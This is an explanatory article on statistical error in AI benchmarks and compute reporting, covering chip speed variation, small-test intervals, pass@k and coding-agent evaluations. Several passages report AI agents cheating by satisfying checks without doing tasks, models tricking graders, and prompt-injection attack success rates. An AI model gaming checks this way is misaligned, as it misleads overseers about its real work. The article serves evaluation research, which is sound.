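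Times for this test typically varied by 7 to 9 percent across the chips in a cluster, and the slowest outliers took 1.5 times as long as the median chip. These percentages aren't directly comparable with MLPerf's, because Sinha and colleagues left out outliers and then divided nearly the full range of times by the median. If the times follow a bell curve, a range of 8 percent corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 1.5 percent.

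Most chips' times varied little between runs. On Summit, the variation for a typical chip was 0.12 percent. An engineer who tested one Summit chip could report a very narrow confidence interval and still be several percent away from the cluster's average. To reduce that error, the engineer would have to test more chips rather than repeat runs on the same one.

Power limits explain much of the difference. Each V100 lowers its clock speed whenever it would otherwise draw more than 300 watts. Because of small manufacturing differences, some chips need more power to run at the same speed. Sinha and colleagues compared two chips that both ran at about 44 °C and drew nearly the same power. One settled at 1,327 MHz and the other at 1,440 MHz, an 8 percent difference in speed. Water cooling made temperatures more even, but not speeds.

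Heat still affects performance in larger systems. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) finds that uneven airflow and power delivery make some chips hotter, which slows them down. Kurzynski (2025), in *Lit Silicon*, shows that the hotter chips in a server also slow the cooler ones during language-model training, because the chips wait for each other's results. Better power management made training up to 6 percent faster.

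Because of this waiting, tests on single chips overestimate the speed of large jobs. When Sinha and colleagues trained ResNet-50, speeds varied by 14 percent on single chips and by 22 percent on groups of four. If one chip in a thousand is unusually slow, a server with eight chips has a 0.8 percent chance of containing at least one, but a cluster with 1,024 chips has a 64 percent chance.

Newer systems show similar differences. *PRISM* (2025) tested 2,944 to 6,808 chips on several matrix multiplications and found variations of 1.6 to 14 percent between chips. Over 1,000 repetitions on one typical chip, times varied by 1 to 6.5 percent. *PACER* (2026) suggests that such changes over time may occur because a program's demands can change within microseconds, while the chip adjusts its power more slowly. In tests of models answering users, *GEM* (2026) found that larger batches widened the gap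 between chips, but the same chips stayed fastest and slowest.

Input data can also affect measured speed. Multiplying matrices full of zeros changes fewer bits inside the chip and can use less power, which may let the chip run at a higher clock speed. In a mixture-of-experts model, the text also determines which experts are used. When MLCommons designed its DeepSeek-V3 task, the load on the experts was uneven for about half of the planned test, so it prepared a starting model that keeps the load balanced for more than 98 percent of the run. Speed test reports should state whether the data was real or synthetic and how much warm-up was excluded.

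### Timing a run that happens only once

A developer can't train a leading model ten times and drop the extremes. MLPerf makes repeated runs practical by using small tasks. Its DeepSeek-V3 task takes about 137 chip-hours on 1,024 GB300 chips, whereas DeepSeek reported using 2.66 million chip-hours, on slower chips, to pretrain the real model. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* points out that real runs last weeks or months, so their effective speed also depends on how well the system handles failures.

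A long run, however, repeats nearly the same work many times. Llama 3.1 405B took roughly 800,000 steps at its largest batch size. The developer can record how long each step takes and publish the distribution.

In a hypothetical stretch of 1,000 steps, 950 take 10 seconds, 49 take 12 seconds, and one takes half an hour because a chip fails and the job has to restart. The median step time is 10 seconds, the trimmed mean is 10.1 and the 99th percentile is 12, but the mean is 11.9. As with Beam's steady utilisation, applying the median step's speed to all the chip-hours would overstate the compute, here by 19 percent. The trimmed mean works well for comparing machines in MLPerf, but here it drops the half-hour step, and a compute estimate has to include that lost time.

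The large number of steps can also create false confidence, because neighbouring steps run on the same chips at similar temperatures and so are not independent measurements. If step times have a standard deviation of 5 percent, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.05 percent for 10,000 steps, which is far smaller than Meta's daily swing of 1 to 2 percent. It would be better to average over whole days and compare days from different parts of the run.

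Developers can also save the model partway through training and run the same 100 steps from there several times, on different days and different groups of chips. Because the data and starting weights are the same each time, the fastest repetition shows how fast the system can run undisturbed, and the median shows its usual speed. Differences between groups would reveal slow chips. The test would use very little compute compared with the full run.

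A developer who publishes a training speed should state the *measurement window*, including which steps it covers, on how many chips, at what batch size and text length, and whether it includes start-up, saving the model and restarts. For the invented stretch, a developer could report a median of 10 seconds per step, a 99th percentile of 12, and 1,000 completed steps in 3.3 hours of elapsed time. If a restart returns the model to an earlier saved copy, the developer should count the repeated steps in the elapsed time but not among the completed ones. To turn these times into utilisation, readers also need the peak rate the developer used.

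The amount of training varies between MLPerf runs because the benchmark fixes the quality the model must reach. This variation mostly disappears in a frontier run, because developers usually decide in advance how many tokens to train on. Chance then affects the model's quality more than it affects the compute used. A developer reporting a finished run to a regulator doesn't need to estimate what repeated runs would have used, because the legal threshold applies to the run that took place. Before training, when the EU expects its first estimate, the developer must allow for restarts and for extra training if the model turns out worse than planned.

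## AIME and TASTE: how much error a small test carries

A benchmark score depends partly on which questions the test happens to contain, and running the same test again does not reduce this source of error. On a small test, the error can be larger than the difference between two models' scores.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for school students. Each year has two papers of 15 questions, which AI developers usually combine into one 30-question test and for years used to rank models. The leading models have now largely solved it, along with much harder tests. Latent Space reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a set of problems by expert mathematicians. AIME is still worth studying because researchers have measured the error in its scores in detail, and many safety tests are not much larger.

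If every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of a score is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. A model that solves 24 of 30 questions scores 80 percent, with a standard error of 7.3 points. The usual 95 percent interval runs from 66 to 94 percent.

### How far AIME scores moved

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on the 2024 AIME and two other sets of mathematics problems. They ran each model 20 times, changing only the seed, which here controls the random choices a model makes while writing.

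The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper figure is hard to believe, because if a model's answers are independent of each other, the standard deviation on 30 questions can't exceed 9.1 points, the value when the model has a 50 percent chance of getting each question right. The paper's results over ten seeds go no higher than 8.9 on the 2024 AIME, so the 15 points may be the distance between the best and worst runs. Even the lower figures make a single run unreliable. A small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers averaged 28.7 percent with a standard deviation of 4.8, so a single run could easily score 20 or 38.

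Scores also depended on the test settings. Changing the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely word, moved scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which restricts the model to its likelier words, moved them by up to 8. Low limits on answer length reduced scores by cutting some answers off before the end. The computer and the test software also affected scores. The developers of the models Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed had used temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and anywhere from 1 to 64 runs.

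When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models under the same conditions, several published gains disappeared. Open-RS1's developers had started from DeepSeek's small model and reported large improvements from reinforcement learning, but in the retest Open-RS1 scored 28.9 percent and the original 28.7. DeepScaleR, also built from DeepSeek's model, scored 37.0, a gain of 8.3 points. With ten runs of each model, the standard error of that gain is 2.6 points, so it is very probably real for these 30 questions. The gain was about as large on the 2025 AIME.

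Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small tests at least ten times and choosing the best temperature for each model. Choosing the best temperature can inflate the score. If all eleven temperatures they tried were equally good and each average had a standard error of 1.5 points, the best would still look about 2.4 points better than the rest by luck. A developer can avoid this by choosing the temperature on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

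### What more runs can reduce

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a large, imaginary pool of similar questions. The variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error, then has two parts:

variance = (variance between questions + variance of repeated answers / K) / n

K is the number of times the model answers each question. The first part of the error comes from the choice of questions, since some are harder for the model than others and a different 30 would have given a different score. The second part arises because the model may answer the same question differently next time. Increasing K shrinks only the second part.

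Repeating the test can do little to reduce the error. DeepSeek's small model scored 28.7 percent, with a standard error of 8.3 points for a single run. Variation between seeds contributes 4.8 points and the choice of questions 6.7, combined by adding their squares and taking the square root. Averaging ten runs takes ten times the compute but lowers the standard error by only a sixth, to 6.9 points, and no number of runs would bring it below 6.7. A single run on a test with four times as many questions would halve the original 8.3 points.

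Lowering the temperature to zero makes a model nearly repeatable, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce the error. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right on each is spread evenly between one third and 100 percent, so it averages 67 percent. At temperature zero it always gives its more probable answer and scores 75 percent, but that score describes a different way of using the model.

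The standard error needs another correction when questions come in related groups. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several questions at once. Miller takes each score's difference from the average and multiplies the differences for every two questions in the same group. He then adds the sum of these products, divided by n², to the variance. This roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which asks the same 250 problems in ten languages.

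For comparing two models, he recommends looking at the same questions side by side:

standard error of the difference = √(A² + B² − 2 × r × A × B)

Suppose one model solves 24 of 30 AIME questions and another solves 21. Both succeed or both fail on 25 questions, the first alone solves four, and the second alone solves one. The scores differ by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 11 if the results are treated as independent. A paired calculation, which accounts for the correlation between the models' scores on individual questions, lowers the standard error to about 7 because the same questions tended to be hard for both models. The 10-point lead is still well within what chance could produce.

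Under plausible assumptions, Miller's formula for planning a test shows that 969 questions are needed to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five. Under similar assumptions, the smallest difference a 30-question test can detect is 34 points with one answer per question, or 19 points with ten.

Developers still publish rankings with much smaller gaps. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduces a test of 99 chemistry problems, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 84.5 percent, GPT-6 Astra 83.3 and GPT-6.1 Sol 82.0. Each score has a standard error of up to 3.9 points. The order of these three could well be due to chance, and readers would need the paired differences between models to tell. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 58.2, is clearly behind.

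### Scores near 0 and 100 percent

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT) to assume that errors follow a bell curve, which is nearly true for tests with thousands of questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that many specialised tests are too small for this assumption. They simulated test results for models whose true ability they had set. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true ability 95 percent of the time did so 92.5 percent of the time.

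The failure is worst for scores near 0 or 100 percent. A model that solves all 30 AIME questions has a calculated standard error of zero, even though it could miss some of another 30. If it solves 29, the interval extends to 103 percent.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every true ability q that is close enough to the observed score p:

(p − q)² ≤ 1.96² × q × (1 − q) / n

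The Wilson interval calculates the error from each possible true accuracy q rather than from the observed score, so its width never shrinks to zero. For 30 right answers out of 30, the 95 percent interval runs from 89 to 100 percent. The other method is Bayesian. It starts by treating every possible accuracy as equally likely and then updates on the results, which gives a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + the number of right answers and 1 + the number of wrong answers. Either method takes a line or two of code.

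For the model with 24 right answers, the Wilson interval is 63 to 90 percent instead of 66 to 94, so the objection matters little for an ordinary capability score in the middle of the range. It matters much more for safety tests, where developers hope to report failure rates close to zero.

### TASTE and its 92 pairs

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether models can judge research on AI safety. A model reads two research proposals and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The final test keeps only the 92 pairs in which a researcher preferred one proposal with strong confidence and by at least two points on a five-point scale.

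The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose correctly on 55 of 92 pairs, or 60 percent. The standard error is 5.1 points, and the Wilson interval runs from just under 50 to 69 percent. Baig and colleagues call this narrowly above chance. Someone guessing by coin toss would get 55 or more pairs right about once in 26 attempts. If 19 people guessed this way independently, the chance that at least one would score that high is about half.

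The other scores also look like guessing. The 19 models average 52 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. Models guessing at random would average about 50 percent, with a standard deviation of about 5.2 points.

Breaking down the results gives better evidence for Fable 5. It scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, and guessing would do that well only about once in a thousand attempts. On the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, it got only about 4 right. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question, although the instructions told them not to. That explanation is believable, but a split that researchers examine after seeing the results is weaker evidence than one they planned.

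The true standard error is probably larger than 5.1 points, because the 92 pairs use only 50 proposals and some proposals appear in ten pairs. A model that badly misjudged one of those proposals could lose 11 points. If the 92 pairs were only as informative as 50 independent pairs, the standard error would be 6.9 points. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences, so the test partly measures agreement with that person.

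The human score is an estimate too. Other researchers' scores agreed with the recorded preferences 77 percent of the time on 85 pairs, with a standard error of 4.5 points. Some pairs were dropped because a few proposals appeared too often, and other ways of choosing which pairs to drop would have given anywhere from 70 to 82 percent. A stricter comparison, which uses only researchers who had scored both proposals, gives 83 percent but covers just 50 pairs.

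The gap between 60 and 77 is about 2.6 standard errors by the simple formula and 1.9 if there are effectively 50 pairs. Fable 5 therefore probably did worse than the researchers, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that it beat chance. However, the comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague before giving their final scores and the models had not.

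Baig and colleagues also tested models that came out a few weeks after Fable 5. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 51 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48 percent. Someone guessing on 92 pairs will score between 40 and 60 percent about 19 times out of 20, so a score slightly below 50 percent doesn't mean that a model prefers bad proposals. Only a score of 39 percent (36 right answers) or lower would suggest that. Opus 5's score doesn't show that judgement got worse after Fable 5, because it fits the simpler explanation that Fable 5's 60 percent was partly luck.

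### No failures in 100 runs

If an agent's true rate of cheating is p, the chance that it never cheats in 100 runs is (1 − p)^100. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is 2.95 percent, so a developer who sees no cheating in 100 runs still can't rule out a true rate of nearly 3 percent. As a rule of thumb, zero failures in n runs puts the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

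The rule assumes independent runs. If the developer ran 25 scenarios four times each, and the agent always behaved the same way within a scenario, there would be only 25 independent observations and the upper limit would be 11 percent.

Gray Swan (2026), a security company, launched a public tracker on 1 December that includes a test of this kind. It measures how often agents cheat by satisfying a check without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives the rates over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest, at 0.8 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1 percent of the time. How much that difference means depends on the number of runs. These are the Wilson intervals for two possible totals:

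| Total runs | Interval for 0.8% | Interval for 4.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.2% to 2.9% | 2.3% to 7.3% |
| 2,500 | 0.5% to 1.2% | 3.4% to 5.0% |

With 250 runs, the two intervals overlap slightly, although a direct test of the difference would still favour GPT-6.2 Astra. With 2,500 runs, they are far apart. But both rows describe only these 25 scenarios. A model can have a 4 percent cheating rate because it cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24, or because it cheats occasionally in all of them. In the first case, replacing that one scenario could move the rate to zero, and more runs of the same 25 scenarios would not reveal this. Readers need the number of runs and failures for each scenario.

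None of this casts doubt on the large differences. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those two might swap ranks on a different set of scenarios, but neither is likely to score near 1 percent.

According to TechRadar, Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents have many chances to cheat each day. An agent with 1,000 chances a day and a true cheating rate of 0.8 percent would cheat about eight times a day.

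### Average, majority vote or best result

There are several ways to score a model's repeated attempts at each task. The table assumes five independent attempts and a majority vote that succeeds when at least three are right.

| Average of single attempts | Majority of five | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 67% | 0.03% |
| 60% | 68% | 99% | 8% |
| 95% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 77% |

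The third column is *pass@5*, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The same model can score very low or nearly perfectly depending on the column, and the ranking of two models can reverse. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepScaleR's training raised its average on the 2024 AIME by 9 points but its pass@10 by only 0.2. Training on worked solutions raised S1.1-7B's average by 5.7 points and its pass@10 by 13.5. DeepScaleR's training seems to have made it more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve, while S1.1-7B's seems to have let it solve new ones.

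Gray Swan's tracker uses different statistics for different risks. For *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, iAfrica reports how often an attack succeeded within 15 tries. The rate was 94.3 percent for the most vulnerable model, from NVIDIA, and 2.3 percent for the best. If every try had the same independent chance of success, those rates would correspond to 17 percent and less than 0.2 percent per try. The 2.3 percent for injection is therefore not directly comparable with the 4.1 percent for cheating, because the injection figure covers up to 15 attempts and the cheating figure covers one.

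Counting any success makes sense for attacks and dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network to test whether models could break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model got in on all 12 attempts, typically at a cost of $168 each. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never got in. If it also had 12 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 22 percent. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 92 percent chance of getting in at least once, and would spend less than $2,000 if each attempt cost about $168.

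One confirmed success proves that a model can do something, but repeated failures may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. The institute said its results show the models' minimum capabilities, not their limits. When testing for a dangerous capability, testers should therefore use good tools, generous budgets and versions of the model without safeguards, and report the best result. They also have to say how many attempts it took, since almost any task with a small chance of success will look solvable after enough attempts.

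The best of several results can exaggerate the danger when an attacker can't recognise success. An attacker who breaks into a network knows it at once, but one who asks a model for ten versions of a dangerous laboratory procedure may get one that works and have no easy way to tell it from the nine that don't. Unless the attacker can test all ten, the average or a majority vote may be closer to what they could achieve.

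The average score is a better measure of reliability than the best of five attempts. A company that lets an agent manage its accounts gets only one attempt at each payment, and it can use the average to estimate how many errors to expect. If a single error could be disastrous, the company also needs to know how the agent does on its worst tasks and whether it succeeds every time. An agent that is right 95 percent of the time completes five payments in a row without an error only 77 percent of the time, if its errors are independent.

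*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) applies a strict rule of this kind to research judgement. It presents each of its 502 two-option questions in both orders and counts an answer only if the model is right both times. A model that always picks the first option averages 50 percent over the two orders but scores zero under this rule, and the zero is more useful to someone who wants to rely on the model's judgement.

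## Coding-agent tests: how machine limits, scaffolds and scoring move a result

A coding agent works on a computer for minutes or hours, so its score depends on that computer and on the software around the model, as well as on the model itself. In a mathematics test, the model only receives a question as text and writes a reply.

The agent gets a task, such as fixing a bug in an existing program. It works in a *container*, a sealed-off part of a computer with its own files and limits on memory and processing power. The *scaffold* is the software that gives the model its tools, runs the commands it writes and returns the output. When the agent finishes or runs out of time, an automatic grader tests the result.

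METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work and judgement that go into one such measurement. METR first tries the model on a small practice set, where its staff choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. For an open-weight model, they also need to find a company that runs it correctly. They then start six runs of each task in a larger set, with limits on time and tokens. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but machines and tasks break, and reviewers must check for runs where the model tricked the grader. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

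### Memory limits in Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. When Anthropic ran it, the scores didn't match the public leaderboard, and machine errors ended as many as 6 percent of the tasks. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces the mismatch to memory and processor settings. Container software has one setting for the amount it guarantees and another for the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run, while the leaderboard's system tolerated such spikes.

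Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource levels, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks each time.

| Resources allowed | Machine errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | baseline |
| Up to 3 times that amount | 2.1% | no clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Giving the agents up to three times the recommended machine resources mostly prevented machine errors in runs that then failed anyway. Beyond that, machine errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from a machine error had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the rise. The agents could now install large packages or run tests that need a lot of memory, which let them solve tasks they couldn't solve before.

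In one task, the agent has to fit a statistical model to data. Some models begin by installing the standard data-science packages, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they have written any code for the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. Loosening the limit therefore changes what the task tests, from working with few resources to making good use of heavy tools, though both are reasonable things to test.

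The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects. Anthropic gave a model ten attempts at each of 227 problems and found that increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points.

Leading models' scores often differ by less than this. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, GPT-6 Astra has 87.4 percent, Claude Fable 5 has 83.8 and GPT-5.5 has 83.2, a gap of 4.2 points between first and third. Entries that ran under the same limits are still comparable, but comparing results that different developers measured themselves is riskier. Anthropic suggests doubting differences of less than 3 points until the developers have documented and matched their setups.

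Terminal-Bench has changed since Anthropic's experiment. Version 2.1 fixed 28 of the 89 tasks, including some whose resource limits were too tight for valid solutions to finish. Version 4.0 uses Anthropic's method for setting limits, which is to run the tasks with ample resources and then choose limits that don't affect the score. It has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceed the token limit, which come from the model rather than the machine.

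### The choice of scaffold

On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 scores 83.8 percent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and 80.5 percent in Terminus 2, a scaffold from the makers of the benchmark. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's scaffold scores between the two, just below the higher one. Each Fable 5 score has a margin of 2.3 points, so chance could explain much of the difference between them.

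When METR (2026) replaced its testing system, Vivaria, with the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks under both. It then calculated each model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. From Vivaria to Inspect, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. In a task-by-task comparison, o3 and GPT-4o scored slightly higher under Vivaria, and the difference was statistically significant. Sonnet 4.5's larger change could have been due to chance. On a bigger set of tasks, o3's two horizons were nearly equal, at 116 and 119 minutes.

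A scaffold can suit one model better than another, so using the same one for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, though it does keep one developer from putting more effort into its scaffold than the others do. Tests for dangerous capabilities should still use the best scaffold available, and developers have to name it in the report.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Agent scores also vary between runs of the same setup. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, using three models and two scaffolds. With a single run per task, the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at temperature zero, where a model should in theory produce the same output every time.

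Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why a language model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Computers round floating-point numbers to a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two fours first gives 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240.

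A model can answer the same question differently each time because of how servers group requests. To work efficiently, a server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software may split up its sums differently for small and large batches, which can slightly change the results. If two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, that small change can decide between them. People often attribute the variation to a chip's many processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a chip, every result was identical.

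Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City, and further differences followed.

The fix is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which made all 1,000 answers identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time to produce 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42, though Thinking Machines hadn't put much effort into speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest cause of differing answers. With deterministic software, LMSYS repeated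 a whole reinforcement learning run and got the same training curve.

One different token can make an agent run a different command, and every later step starts from the files that command changed. Deterministic software lets an auditor replay a run and see what went wrong, if the auditor uses the same chip and software versions. It doesn't make the score more accurate, because rounding the same way every time only reproduces one of the possible scores.

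### Faulty tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified has a more serious problem that more runs can't fix. OpenAI released this set of 500 problems in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original benchmark. Each problem comes from a real bug report, and the agent has to change the program so that it passes tests the agent can't see. For a while, most developers reported their scores on it.

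OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent), which make up 16 percent of the whole benchmark. In 49 of the 82, the tests require details of one particular solution, and in 26 they check for features the task description doesn't mention. One set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

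If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, and the best model at the time scored 80.9 percent. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, probably partly from memory, since the problems and their solutions are public and models can learn them in training. In its reasoning on one task, GPT-5.2 mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but the task didn't, and correctly recalled which software version introduced it.

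To look for more such cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models about every problem, with up to 15 turns to elicit memorized details. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some original fixes. Gemini produced details of the task and the solution when given only a problem's ID number.

Faulty tests lower a score and remembered answers raise it, so the two errors partly cancel, probably to a different degree for each model. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. Both groups examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter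 had flagged, so they would have missed any faults in the rest.

The best model had passed 80.3 percent of those tasks and failed 144. Both counts of broken tasks are higher than 144, so the model must have passed dozens of broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so incomplete that a partial fix passes, so a high score on a flawed benchmark can hide false passes as well as false failures. This matters for safety because OpenAI uses such results in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards.

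FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, instead grades whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. By that standard, a correct fix shouldn't fail because of a function name that the task didn't mention. However, the result depends more on judgement, since two maintainers may disagree about the same code.

### METR's time horizon

A percentage score on any of these benchmarks depends on how hard the tasks are and becomes uninformative once models solve nearly all of them. METR's time horizon avoids a fixed maximum by expressing ability in terms of how long tasks take humans. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For tasks without a reliable human time, METR uses an estimate.

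METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50 percent time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. Setting the chance to 80 percent gives a different horizon:

80 percent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours and its 80 percent horizon at just over one hour. The gap is large because the curve is shallow. With a slope (β) of 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is a tenth of the 50 percent horizon. If β were 1, it would be a quarter, or three hours.

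A 12-hour horizon means that an agent is expected to solve about half of the tasks that take people 12 hours. The agent usually finishes much faster than people do, and its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

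The 80 percent horizon isn't an independent measurement of reliability. METR (2026) warns that the fitted curve has too few parameters to fit easy and hard tasks separately, so improvement on hard tasks can lower the 80 percent horizon. Similarly, better results on easy tasks can lower the 50 percent horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length.

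Other reasonable choices also lower the estimate for Opus 4.6:

| Method | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | about 10 to 11 hours |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | about 8 hours, but anywhere from 5 to 12 is possible |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7.2 hours |

The last row shows how much a few tasks can change the result on a small test set. Almost all of the difference comes from a few published tasks in AI research, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.

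### Why the interval is so wide

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR calculates it with a *bootstrap*, which randomly samples task families from the roughly 80 in the benchmark, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It samples the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task in the same way, fits a new curve, and repeats the process many times. The spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval.

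Some draws contain few long tasks that the model failed, so the fitted curve crosses 50 percent at a very long task length. The benchmark had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of 66 hours is far beyond anything METR had tested. Adding long tasks narrows the interval more than repeating the existing ones. In January 2026, METR expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

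The new tasks also changed the estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons for versions of GPT-4 fell by a third to more than half. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on the method, had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019.

METR's interval leaves out errors in the human times. METR had measured those times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and it thinks one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty and got intervals 14 percent wider. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version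 of the analysis because, as with compute, a consistent error doesn't change the growth rate. So the trend is better supported than any single model's horizon.

Time horizons can rise steadily while ability improves unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. So extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

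### When the tasks run out

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model solves nearly all the long tasks, the data can set a lower limit on its time horizon but only a loose upper limit.

METR responded on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

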